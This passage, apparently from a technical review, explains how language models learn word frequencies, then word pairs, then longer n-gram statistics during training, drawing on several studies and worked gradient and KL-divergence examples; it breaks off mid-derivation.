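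Frequency also largely determines when a network learns each word. Chang and Bergen counted a word as learned at the training step where its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. Word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in the logarithm of that step, compared with about 1% of the variation in the age at which children start to say a word. The networks learned words such as "a", "and" and "the" first, and words such as "giraffe" and "popsicle" last.

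### Five runs and the higher orders

Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained five copies of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on English web text, each with different random starting weights and a different data order, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint they measured the model's surprisal on the same million held-out tokens and correlated it with the surprisal of n-gram models built from the training text. When a sequence of tokens did not occur in the training text, the n-gram model used a shorter sequence.

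The correlation with the unigram model peaked near step 1,000, after about 33 million tokens of training. The correlations with the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

The text the models generated went through similar changes. At step 0, they produced random tokens. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, the models repeated common short phrases. "Of the first" appeared in 86.5% of their completions, and at least twice in 71.1%. By step 10,000, they mostly wrote coherent sentences, although 10.8% of completions still repeated some three-word phrase at least three times. That share fell to 4.7% by the end of training.

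These percentages make the predictions look narrower than they were. Chang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If one token is five times as probable as another, the model chooses it over 200 times as often at this temperature. A model that had learned the unigram frequencies exactly would also produce little besides "the" and punctuation.

The samples and the correlations also don't match exactly. At step 1,000, the models were writing phrases that require at least some information about word pairs, yet their surprisals were at their most unigram-like. This is probably because low-temperature samples show only the few most probable tokens, whereas the correlation covers a million tokens, many of them rare. The models could already have been using word pairs to rank the most probable tokens while still giving most other tokens a probability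 close to their frequency. If so, the stages overlap, and a peak in correlation marks when one kind of statistic best describes the predictions overall.

Chang and colleagues also compared the five runs and found that they agreed closely throughout, with correlations above 0.95 after step 1,000. The runs were most alike near the unigram peak, became less alike until they approached the 5-gram model, and then grew more alike for the rest of training. Chang and colleagues infer that the runs generalise somewhat differently once they go beyond word pairs.

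### Tokens that a model "forgets"

The loss averaged over a whole text falls smoothly, but the surprisal of a single token in its context can rise and fall. To measure the rises, Chang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal over training and added up every increase. They call the total the token's forgettability. A token whose surprisal falls from 15 bits to 6, rises to 10 and then falls to 4 has a forgettability of 4 bits, the size of the rise from 6 to 10.

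One high-scoring token is "lane" in a passage about a software tool named fastlane, where it follows the words "handles tedious tasks so fast". All five runs produced similar peaks and dips for this token. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Each run saw the data in a different order, so the rises must come from some change that happens in every run and makes these tokens less probable, not from an unlucky batch of text.

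Forgettability is higher for tokens that an n-gram model would predict poorly. A token's frequency accounts for 8.3% of the variation in forgettability, and adding its 5-gram probability accounts for another 14.9 percentage points. This supports the idea that a model's predictions for likely continuations stabilize early, while its predictions for unlikely ones keep changing. But even with four more properties, including context length and part of speech, the regression accounts for only 27.2% of the variation.

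Some of these tokens recover. Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens that were in the top 5% for forgettability but ended training among the 5% with the lowest surprisal. For 92% of them, surprisal jumped by more than 2.5 bits and later came back down.

Models predict other tokens best in the unigram stage. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that had very low 5-gram probabilities and appeared to have been learned very early. Of these, 89% reached their lowest surprisal within the first 1,000 steps, and their surprisal then rose substantially and fluctuated for the rest of training. 96% of them never improved on chance by more than 5%, so what looked like early learning was only a small, temporary drop in surprisal.

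Chang and colleagues warn that such forgetting doesn't always mean the model has become worse. Suppose a model trained on the ten-word corpus is tested on the sentence "the saw cut the branch". A unigram table gives "saw" a probability of 10%, for a surprisal of 3.3 bits. A model that has learned which words follow "the" gives "saw" a much lower probability, because in the corpus "saw" is a verb that follows "cat". Its surprisal on this sentence is higher, but it predicts text like the corpus better. The new distribution can be closer to the true one even when it gives the token that occurred a lower probability.

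### Grammatical judgements

Surprisal on ordinary text reflects many abilities at once. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) looked specifically at grammar, using BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable. For example, "Galileo had talked to Bell" is acceptable, but "This car had talked to Bell" is not. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

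Choshen and colleagues correlated each checkpoint's accuracies on the 67 tests with an n-gram model's accuracies on the same tests. A high correlation means that the two models tend to do well and badly on the same tests. Most of the comparisons used a small four-layer GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia and books.

A unigram model uses only word frequencies, not grammar, but it scores 100% on seven of these tests and 98.1% on another because the acceptable sentences happen to contain the more common words. It scores 0% on eight other tests, where the unacceptable sentences contain the more common words. Early in training, the network's accuracies correlated strongly with the unigram model's. The network passed six of the eight tests that the unigram model passes. It also scored 0% on three of the eight that the unigram model fails, well below the 50% expected from guessing, though its accuracy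 on those three later rose. The resemblance was only partial even at the start, because the network already passed four of the tests that the unigram model fails.

The correlation with the unigram model soon dropped. The correlations with the 2- to 5-gram models stayed high throughout, but they also peaked early and then declined. From some point on, the bigram model was the best match among the n-gram models, whereas Chang and colleagues found that the best match moves up to 5-grams. But the two measures are very different. A list of 67 accuracies is a coarse summary of a model, and a change in the model's probabilities affects the list only if it changes which sentence of a pair is more probable.

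Choshen and colleagues also trained two restricted copies of the network. One averaged over all earlier words, ignoring their order (a "bag of words"), and the other averaged over only the last five. Early in training, the full network's accuracies correlated better with both copies than with any n-gram model. Later, the n-gram models, which use word order, became the better match. Choshen and colleagues conclude that networks at first rely on which words came before, and only later on their order.

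If that is right, the first stages are less like n-gram tables than the simple account suggests. But the restricted copies are neural networks trained on the same text in the same way, and Choshen and colleagues show in the same paper that neural language models share tendencies that n-gram models lack. Some of the early agreement could come from this similarity, though it can't explain why the agreement faded, because the copies were still neural networks.

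On some tests the network started well and then got worse, in a few cases falling to nearly 0%. Choshen and colleagues looked at several of these tests by hand and found that a simple rule can solve some of them. In one test on pronouns, a model gets a perfect score by always preferring words like "she" to words like "herself", which an n-gram model can easily learn to do. As the network relied less on such simple preferences, it lost points that it had been getting for the wrong reason.

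A larger GPT-2 model with 12 layers showed similar trends. A TransformerXL, another type of transformer, also showed some of them, but its curves were flatter and its agreement with the bag-of-words copies did not drop. Choshen and colleagues suggest this is because it had reached only an early stage of learning.

### Three phases in 1,418 model instances

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen made the broadest comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They tested 1,418 training checkpoints from models including the Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-2, and 18 networks they trained themselves.

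Those 18 networks allow a comparison between architectures. Six were Pythia-style transformers, six used Mamba (a state-space model) and six used RWKV (a modern kind of recurrent network). Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. All 18 were similar in size, with between 130 and 169 million parameters, and a network of each kind was trained on the same text at the same steps.

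Michaelov and colleagues evaluated every network on about 78,000 words in sentence context, from web pages outside the training data. For each word, they compared the network's log-probability with those from n-gram models up to n = 5. In all the networks, including Mamba and RWKV, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 networks correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures.

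One difficulty with such correlations is that the n-gram models resemble each other. A common word tends to have a high 5-gram probability too, so a network that has learned only frequencies will correlate with a 5-gram model. Michaelov and colleagues therefore used a linear regression, which estimates the contribution of each predictor while holding the others fixed:

log p(network) = a + b₁ × unigram + b₂ × 5-gram + b₃ × similarity.

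Here "unigram" and "5-gram" are log-probabilities. "Similarity" measures how close the word's meaning is to the meanings of the words before it, using word vectors from a separate program. The team put all the variables on the same scale so that the coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ are comparable.

The coefficients changed in three phases.

| Phase | Unigram coefficient | 5-gram coefficient | Similarity coefficient |
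|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises sharply to its peak | stays near zero or dips slightly below | rises |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply | dips briefly in some cases |
| 3 | changes slowly and levels off | changes slowly and levels off | remains positive |

The models went through the stages in the same order, though the exact steps differed. N-gram counts from the corpus that a network had not trained on gave nearly the same results as counts from its own training corpus, which suggests that the networks were matching general statistics of English more than quirks of the text they trained on.

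At the peak of the unigram coefficient, frequency, 5-grams and similarity of meaning together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in a network's log-probabilities, depending on the model. The share then fell along with the coefficient but stayed at or above half. It was lower than that only at the very start of training (up to step 128 in the smallest model and step 32 in most others). The later fall was greatest in the largest Pythia models. These models also began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the third phase, so by then their predictions probably depended on more complex patterns.

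Michaelov and colleagues emphasise that the unigram coefficient never falls back to zero. If two words have the same 5-gram probability and are equally close in meaning to their contexts, the networks still give the more common word a higher probability on average. They interpret this as a lasting bias towards frequent words.

A good predictor might also show such a preference. Many five-word sequences occur only once or twice even in a very large corpus, so their 5-gram probabilities are unreliable. If a four-word sequence occurs once and "dog" follows it, the 5-gram probability of "dog" is 100%. A good predictor would also give some weight to how common each word is overall, as practitioners do when they smooth an n-gram table. The regression can't distinguish this adjustment from a harmful bias.

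The smaller models stayed closer to low-order n-gram models, but by the end of training they correlated with the higher-order ones about as well as the larger models did. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may have to rely on simple relations between words because their capacity is limited.

### Stages found without n-gram tables

In all these studies, researchers chose n-gram models in advance and looked for the point in training when the language model matched each one most closely. This method could make a continuous process look like a series of stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first divided training into stages by another method, then examined what the model had learned in each.

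The method measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. We can often change some combinations of a network's weights without affecting the loss, a property called degeneracy. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this degeneracy. Near a local minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks (with an extra logarithmic factor in some cases).

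With a single weight w and a loss of w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A lower λ means more degeneracy. In a real network, Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ by making small random changes to the weights at each checkpoint and measuring the average increase in loss.

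They applied this to a transformer with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. They marked a stage boundary wherever λ briefly stopped rising or falling. This gave five stages, and similar divisions appeared in runs with other random seeds.

In the first stage, the small transformer learned bigram statistics, and its predictions came close to the bigram table. The KL divergence between the two fell to about 0.3 nats, or 0.43 bits. For a rough comparison, a model that predicted from word frequencies alone would have been 3.86 bits away in Chang and Bergen's data, which used a different vocabulary.

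In the second stage, the model began to use its position vectors, which encode each token's position in the text, and learned common longer n-grams. This order makes sense for a transformer, which needs attention for trigrams but not for bigrams. The result also fits Choshen and colleagues' finding that word order becomes important only after an initial period.

In the third and fourth stages, the model developed the two parts of an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues a repeated pattern. If "Mr Dursley" occurred earlier in a text and "Mr" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Dursley". Attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that attend to the previous token formed in the third stage. In the fourth, other heads formed that use this information to find the token that followed the earlier "Mr". In-context learning improved sharply at this time. The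 model had learned n-gram statistics of the training corpus before it learned to use patterns within a single text.

This supports the existence of stages, because the calculation of λ doesn't involve n-grams. But Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then searched for changes in behaviour that matched them, so a different set of tests might have suggested different names for the stages. The theory behind λ also applies strictly only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues rely on the estimates being stable in practice. Their language model also lacks the part of each layer that processes positions separately, which nearly all large models have.

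### Comparing the measures

The studies agree that the fit to low-order n-gram models rises early and later falls. They disagree, or seem to, about when this happens.

| Study | Networks | Measure of n-gram fit | Best unigram fit | Best bigram fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Bergen | two LSTMs, GPT-2 and BERT, 37 to 109 million parameters | KL divergence, with the n-gram table as the true distribution | early; step shown only in a plot | after the unigram minimum; step shown only in a plot |
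| Chang and colleagues | five runs of GPT-2, 124 million parameters | correlation of surprisals | about step 1,000 | after the unigram peak; step shown only in a plot |
| Choshen and colleagues | mainly a four-layer GPT-2 | correlation of accuracies on 67 grammar tests | near the start of training | early; step shown only in a plot |
| Michaelov and colleagues | transformers, Mamba and RWKV, 14 million to 12 billion parameters | correlation of log-probabilities | differs between models | after the unigram peak; differs between models |
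| Hoogland and colleagues | two-layer transformer, about 3 million parameters | KL divergence | no separate unigram stage | first of five stages |

Step counts are not comparable across these studies, partly because the amount of text per step varies widely. Chang and colleagues used about 33,000 tokens per step, while the Pythia models used about 2 million. For example, the loss minima that Belrose and colleagues found for Pythia on n-gram-sampled text come well before step 1,000, while the unigram peak in the GPT-2 runs comes at about step 1,000. Counted in tokens, however, the Pythia minima come later, after at least 130 million tokens compared with 33 million for the GPT-2 peak.

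The phases don't start after a consistent number of tokens either. Michaelov and colleagues found that networks trained on half a million tokens per step generally entered the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step contained a quarter as much text. Model size has no consistent effect on the timing. Larger Pythia models reached the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models reached them later.

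The learning rate matters too. Chang and Bergen used a warm-up of 10,000 steps, as did Choshen and colleagues, so at step 1,000 the learning rate had reached only a tenth of its maximum.

The measures can also reach their best values at different times, because a correlation ignores the overall scale of the log-probabilities. Suppose a network has learned which words in the ten-word corpus are more common but understates the differences, giving "the" 21%, "dog" 17% and each of the other words 12%. These are the square roots of the unigram probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. The correlation with the unigram table's log-probabilities is already 1, but the KL divergence is still 0.04 bits. As the network learns the full differences, the divergence falls to zero and the correlation stays at 1.

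KL divergence also covers every possible next token, whereas the correlations use only the token that actually occurred. If we treat the n-gram table as the true distribution, the divergence grows very large when a network becomes confident. After "the", the bigram table gives "dog" two thirds and "cat" one third. Suppose the earlier text makes it clear that a dog is meant, and the network gives "dog" 99.9% and "cat" 0.1%. The divergence is 2.4 bits with the table as the true distribution, but only 0.57 bits with the network's prediction as the true distribution. A few such confident predictions can raise the average divergence considerably, even if the network's other predictions still match the table.

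## Why simple statistics come first: the network or the data

Researchers disagree about why language models learn word frequencies before word pairs, and pairs before longer patterns. One view is that the network and its training cause this order, because gradient descent learns low-order statistics first, whatever the data. The clearest evidence is Refinetti and colleagues' solution for a single neuron, in which the order follows from the equations for the weights. Belrose and colleagues' moment expansion also supports this view, though it needs more assumptions.

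The cause could also lie in the data. *Position* raises, but does not test, the possibility that networks simply learn whatever occurs most often, and that nature, or the way people collect data, makes common patterns easy to describe with low-order statistics. This might also explain spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn the slow variations of a function before the rapid ones.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the prediction task may be the largest, perhaps decisive, factor. A word that has been common so far is likely to occur again, and a word that often follows a certain phrase is likely to follow it again. Anything that learns to predict the next word should therefore learn n-gram statistics along the way. Their evidence is that transformers, Mamba and RWKV all go through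 the same phases, which counts against explanations that depend on attention. But all these networks learned by gradient descent from English text, so the training method or the data could also explain the similarity.

The explanations are hard to tell apart because shorter word patterns also tend to be more common in any text. A pair of words can't be more common than either of its words, and a run of three can't be more common than the pairs in it. We can separate the explanations only by comparing unrelated patterns. For example, "Holmes" is very likely after "Sherlock", but the pair is rare in most text. "The" is especially likely after "one of", and that three-word pattern is very common. A network should learn the "Sherlock Holmes" pattern first if length decides, but "one of the" first if frequency decides.

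### What the first gradients favour

We can work out part of the answer from the loss. The function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities is called the softmax. Before applying it, some models add a fixed number to each token's score, called its output bias, which is the same in every context. Averaged over the training text, with surprisal in nats, the gradient of the loss on the bias of token v is

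average predicted probability of v − frequency of v.

Gradient descent moves a weight in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the bias rises if the model predicts the token too rarely.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained model gives each token a probability of about 0.00002. For a token that makes up 5% of the text, the gradient on its bias is 0.00002 − 0.05 = −0.04998, so the bias rises quickly. For a token that occurs once in a million, the gradient is 0.00002 − 0.000001 = +0.000019, so the bias falls slowly. This fall explains why Chang and Bergen's networks at first made "lollipop" less probable than chance. The gradient reaches zero when the average prediction equals the token's frequency, so a model that could change only its biases would end up as a unigram table.

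Now suppose the model also has one adjustable score for every pair of tokens, which it adds to the score of v whenever u is the current token. In a transformer, the direct path from the embedding to the output matrix, without attention, does roughly this job. The gradient on the pair's score is

frequency of u × predicted probability of v after u − frequency of the pair.

Once the model predicts by frequency alone, the first part of this formula is the frequency the pair would have if its two tokens were independent, so the gradient is this expected frequency minus the actual one. If u makes up 5% of the text and v 0.8%, the expected frequency is 0.05 × 0.008 = 0.0004. If the pair actually occurs at a frequency of 0.001, the gradient is −0.0006, which is about 83 times smaller than the gradient on the bias of the 5% token.

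Before the model has learned any word frequencies, the gradient on the pair's score is larger in magnitude, at 0.05 × 0.00002 − 0.001 = −0.000999. But about two fifths of this comes only from v being more common than one token in 50,000, so even the pair scores partly reflect word frequency at first.

A pattern's frequency matters as well as its order. For a token that occurs once in 20,000, the gradient on the bias is 0.00002 − 0.00005 = −0.00003, and a gradient of −0.0006 is 20 times as large. A model can therefore learn a common pair before it learns the frequencies of rare words accurately. This fits the samples that Chang and colleagues collected at step 1,000, when their models repeated common short phrases even though the models' surprisals were still closest to those of a unigram table. But a rare pair like "Sherlock Holmes" has a small gradient however strongly its words are associated,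 because the gap between its actual and expected frequency can't exceed its actual frequency.

Longer patterns are also slower to learn at first. An earlier token affects the prediction through the embedding, the matrices of an attention layer and the output matrix, which are multiplied together. The gradient on one weight in this chain contains the product of the others, so it is small at the start of training, when those weights are small.

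Suppose every weight starts at 0.1, the path for a pair has two weights, and the path for a longer pattern has four. Suppose also that the pair and the longer pattern exceed their expected frequencies by the same amount.

| What the model has to learn | Gap between actual and predicted frequency | Other weights in the path | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a 5% token, through its bias | 0.04998 | none | 0.04998 |
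| Pair more common than expected | 0.0006 | 0.1 | 0.00006 |
| Longer pattern more common than expected | 0.0006 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0000006 |

The gradient for the longer pattern is 100 times smaller than the pair's, even though both patterns are equally far from their expected frequencies. It also grows faster as the weights increase. When they reach 0.5, the product of the other three is 0.125, which is 125 times its starting value, so the model can seem to learn nothing for a long time and then learn the pattern suddenly. An untrained transformer also spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, which weakens the signal from any one position. This may be why Choshen and colleagues found that networks at first rely on which words came before and only later on their order.

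On this calculation, both sides are partly right. The frequency of a pattern limits the size of the error the model can correct. The number of weights that must work together determines how much of that error reaches any one of them. This second effect comes from the network and would remain even if all patterns in the data were equally common.

### Where the calculation falls short

The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar adaptive optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. A weight with a small but steady gradient then moves about as far at each step as one with a large gradient, so the 83-fold difference between the bias and the pair score could largely disappear.

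Common patterns would still have some advantage. A batch of two million tokens contains about 2,000 examples of the pair above, but only about two of a pair that occurs once in a million tokens. The gradient for the rare pair changes a lot from batch to batch, and many of its steps cancel out. Real networks also have no separate weight for each pair. Pairs that begin with the same token share its embedding, so the common pairs largely determine how the embedding changes. These effects suggest that the order should survive under Adam, but they don't show how large the advantage would be.

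The other difficulty is that many models have no output bias. They can store token frequencies without one if part of the last layer's vector is the same in every context, because the output matrix turns that part into a fixed contribution to each token's score. Models with an output bias seem to do this too. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) found that output biases that started at zero hardly changed during training, even though the models' predictions came to match the unigram distribution.

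A likely reason is that each token has only one bias but hundreds of output weights. Suppose the constant part of the vector consists of 512 numbers, each equal to 1, and the bias and every weight move by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score. The weights together then raise the score by 0.512, while the bias raises it by 0.001. The formula for the bias still gives the direction in which the token's average score should move, but the weights produce most of the change.

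### Giving a model the word frequencies in advance

If models spend their first few hundred steps learning word frequencies, developers could save that time by supplying the frequencies. Meister and colleagues did this by setting each output bias to the logarithm of the token's frequency before training. The softmax then makes the probability of a token proportional to

frequency of the token × exp(score from the context).

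The rest of the network only has to learn how the context changes the odds. In the example above, v follows u 2% of the time but makes up 0.8% of the text, so the factor to learn is about 2.5.

They tested this on translation models, which predict each word of a translation from the source sentence and the words already translated. The models were transformers with six layers for reading the source and six for writing the translation, trained with Adam. The datasets covered translation from German to English, between English and Afrikaans, and between English and Rundi, and ranged from about 150,000 to 4.5 million sentence pairs. For each dataset, they compared the frequency bias with a bias of zero and with no bias, using five random seeds.

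The measure of translation quality was BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches one written by a person. Learning speed was the average BLEU on validation data over the first 20,000 of the about 50,000 steps that the models needed to converge. The frequency bias gave a higher average on five of six datasets. Final quality with the bias was also as good or better on five of the six, which is more surprising, since the other models had plenty of time to learn the frequencies themselves.

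Meister and colleagues suggest two reasons for the better final quality. Changes at the start of training may have lasting effects, or the network may have more capacity for other things when it doesn't need to store frequencies. To look into the second, they removed the bias from trained models and examined the scores from context alone. In models whose bias had started at zero, these scores were still higher for common words. In models whose bias had started with the word frequencies, the trend reversed, so the bias seems to store frequency in place of the rest of the network.

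They also tried the opposite, changing the loss for the first part of training to reward predictions that differed from the unigram distribution, then switching back to the normal loss. They thought early reliance on frequency might be why some models prefer common words in the wrong contexts. But the resulting models were no better than normally trained ones, and some were worse, including on text from other sources. At least for translation, the frequency stage does not appear to be harmful.

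These results don't settle whether the network or the data causes models to learn simple statistics first, because starting with the word frequencies would save training time in either case. The experiments also measured translation quality rather than n-gram fit, so they don't show whether a model that starts with the frequencies learns word-pair statistics sooner.

### Changing the order of the training text

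If the data determines what a model learns first, changing the order of the texts might change the stages of learning. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same pieces of the Pile in four different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the pieces by the age at which people learn their words, how common the words are, or the variety of their verbs. The models had between 14 million and 1 billion parameters, and the main runs covered 300 billion tokens.

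To find phases, they calculated 14 properties of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size. They then fitted a single hidden Markov model to runs of the 14-million-parameter network in all four orders. This statistical method assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states (here five) and estimates how a run moves between them. The runs went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. For example, sorting by word frequency lengthened the second phase, while the other two sorted orders lengthened the third.

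Although the sequence of phases remained stable, the order of the texts did affect some abilities. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on a BLiMP test of quantifiers by about 14 percentage points on average compared with random order.

The result is only weak evidence against the data explanation, because the phases describe the weights and are not n-gram stages. Researchers place the early learning phase at roughly steps 1,000 to 10,000, whereas the Pythia models' loss on unigram and bigram text reaches its minimum by step 256. Sorting also changed when the models saw each kind of text. The word-frequency order put much of the computer code early, medical abstracts near the middle and web pages late.

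A more basic problem is that every piece was an unbroken run of 2,048 tokens. Reordering the pieces could change which words were common early in training, but single tokens would still be more common than the pairs that contained them, and pairs more common than the triples that contained them.

### Counting within a single text

Researchers have more control over artificial text. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next token depends only on the current one or, in higher-order chains, on the last few. Text sampled from a bigram table is one example.

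The n-gram statistics described so far come from the whole training corpus, and the network stores them in its weights. With in-context learning, a transformer can also estimate such statistics from the text it is reading. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this ability in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They drew every training sequence from a different Markov chain, usually with two or three possible tokens. Averaged over all the chains, every token is equally common, so token frequencies from the whole corpus are useless and the model has to count within each sequence.

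In the sequence A B A A B A, four of the six tokens are A, so a model that counts single tokens will predict another A. But the tokens that followed A were B, A and B. The best estimate from these pairs adds one to each count to allow for the small sample, which gives B a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%.

A transformer with two attention layers first gave every token the same probability. It then predicted from the single-token counts in each sequence, and its loss hardly improved for a long time before dropping suddenly as the model began using pair counts. The KL divergence between the model's predictions and the single-token predictions fell and later rose, much like the divergence from a unigram table in models trained on ordinary text. A similar experiment with second-order chains showed a fourth stage, in which the model used runs of three tokens.

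The long plateau may occur because pair counts need a kind of induction circuit, with one attention layer to fetch the previous token and another to match it with the current one. Transformers with a single layer never reached the pair solution. Frequency is an unlikely explanation because, with only two tokens, each token makes up half the text on average and each pair about a quarter.

Edelman and colleagues worked out the first training steps in a simplified model with one set of weights for each of these jobs. In the first step, the weights for matching tokens move in the right direction, with those that match a token with itself growing about four times as much as the others. The weights that determine how far to look back don't get a useful gradient yet. Their gradient mostly pushes them towards not looking back at all, which amounts to counting single tokens while the matching weights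 are nearly equal. Looking back one position becomes the strongest option only after the second step. As in a chain of small weights, one part of the network has to change before the other gets a useful gradient.

The analysis also predicts that, as a side effect, the model will briefly attend three and five tokens back as well as one, although this doesn't help. Edelman and colleagues saw the same pattern in real transformers shortly before the sudden drop in loss. But the simplified model spent little or no time at the single-token solution, so it doesn't fully explain why real transformers stay there so long.

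Another of their experiments supports the explanation based on the data. They trained transformers on chains for which single-token counts predict the next token no better than guessing. The transformers learned the pair solution much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. A simple statistic therefore comes first only if it lowers the loss. Belrose and colleagues suspected the same because networks never classified photographs of house numbers by average brightness. When the single-token solution is useful, it appears to delay the pair solution.

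### Why the loss levels off

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains the plateaus by showing that the gradient is almost zero at each simpler solution. Suppose v follows u 3% of the time when a certain token comes before u and 1% of the time otherwise, and that both cases are equally common. A model that uses only u predicts 2% in both cases, which is 1 percentage point too low in the first and 1 point too high in the second. For a weight that raises the score of v equally in both cases, the two gradients cancel. To improve, the model needs a weight that responds differently in the two cases, but a model that ignores the earlier token has almost no such response.

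This step of their proof applies to any next-token prediction, including n-grams learned from a corpus. Their main theorem covers only a simplified two-layer transformer that estimates n-grams within each input, and the gradient vanishes completely only when the inputs are infinitely long and the weights are infinitely large.

They tested the theory on second-order chains with five possible tokens and sequences of 32 tokens, again training with Adam. At first, both attention heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly over the earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model predicted from pair counts. Then one head switched to the token two places back, and the model could use runs of three. The stages therefore don't depend on plain gradient descent, although the size of the first gradients can't fully explain them under Adam.

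The theory explains why training pauses at simpler solutions, but not which one comes first. In these chains, the last token is no more important on average than the one before it. Varre and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a model that matches only the token two places back can also be at a near-stationary point. In ordinary text, the nearest word is usually the most informative, so the data may determine which pair the model learns first there.

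### Patterns learned from the corpus

Evidence about n-grams within one input may not apply to n-grams learned from a corpus. A transformer can predict from a corpus-wide bigram table without attention, but it needs two attention layers to predict from pair counts within one text. Ordinary language models could therefore learn pair statistics after a much shorter delay than the models in these experiments.

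In studies of corpus-wide patterns in artificial text, networks also learn simpler solutions first or get stuck on them. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) describes earlier work in which shallow transformers trained on first-order Markov chains often settled on predictions that ignored the current token, while deeper ones learned the pair statistics. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), GPT-2-style transformers trained on sequences from artificial grammars first used trigram statistics to predict the last token and later learned the grammar's rules in stages. The plateaus that Rende and colleagues saw on artificial sequences fit this pattern.

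In all these cases the simpler statistics were useful. The results therefore show that networks learn simple statistics first when they could learn either simple or complex ones, but not what happens when the simple pattern is rare and the complex one is common.

### Separating order from frequency

An artificial corpus could test this directly. Suppose most of it is random tokens, with two rules added. Under the pair rule, a rare token X is always followed by Y, and X occurs once in 10,000 tokens. Under the triple rule, common blocks begin with two tokens drawn at random from A and B, and the third token is C if the first two are the same and D if they differ. Knowing only one of the first two tokens doesn't help predict the third, so the model has to use both.

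If the blocks make up 30% of the corpus, the triple rule applies at one position in ten, which makes it 1,000 times as common as the pair rule. Researchers could track the surprisal of Y after X separately from the surprisal of C and D. The model should learn the pair rule first if a rule's order determines how early the model learns it, and the triple rule first if frequency does.

The gradient calculation predicts that both matter, so a single corpus would not be enough. A better experiment would vary the frequency of the pair rule to find the frequency at which the model learns both rules at the same time, which would show how much extra frequency makes up for the extra order. Repeating the runs with plain gradient descent and with Adam would show how much the answer depends on the optimiser, and moving A and B further from C and D would separate the effect of distance from that of order.

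None of the experiments described here makes this comparison. Edelman and colleagues changed how useful single-token counts are, but not how common a pair is relative to a longer pattern. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) comes closer, using Markov chains whose rules stay fixed across the corpus and assign different importance to different past positions. Such a chain could give a distant token more influence than a nearby one, which would separate the effect of distance from that of strength. To separate order from frequency, the chain would also need rules that depend on several tokens jointly, at frequencies the experimenter can set independently.

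## Whether a worse fit means the statistics were lost

A model's predictions can stop matching the bigram table even if the model still retains the statistics about which words follow which. Bigram fit compares the table with predictions that the model makes from the whole context, so the fit can get worse either because the model has lost those statistics or because it now combines them with information from further back. Showing that the model has lost them therefore requires separate evidence.

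### Why better predictions fit the table less well

Suppose the word after "bat" is always "flew" or "broke". Half the passages containing "bat" are about caves, and "flew" follows 90% of the time. The other half are about baseball, and "flew" follows 10% of the time. The bigram table pools all the passages, so it gives "flew" 50%. A perfect predictor uses the earlier words, so it gives "flew" 90% in the cave passages and 10% in the baseball passages.

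With the perfect predictor's distribution as the true one, its divergence from the table in a cave passage is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits.

The baseball passages give the same figure. With the table as the true distribution, the divergence is 0.737 bits. A model that knew only the table would have zero divergence in both directions, but its loss on these passages would be 1 bit per prediction, compared with 0.469 bits for the perfect predictor. The difference is 0.531 bits, the same as the first divergence.

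This is true in general. Let u be the last token, c the context before it and x the next token. A perfect predictor gives each x its true probability, P(x | c, u). The bigram table gives B(x | u), which is the average of P(x | c, u) over all contexts that end in u, with common contexts counting for more. In any one context, D(P‖B) is the table's expected surprisal minus the perfect predictor's. Averaged over a whole text,

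average D(P‖B) = loss of the bigram table − loss of the perfect predictor.

The table's loss is the uncertainty about the next token given only u, and the perfect predictor's loss is the uncertainty given both u and the earlier context c. The difference is the information that c adds about the next token once u is known, which is called conditional mutual information.

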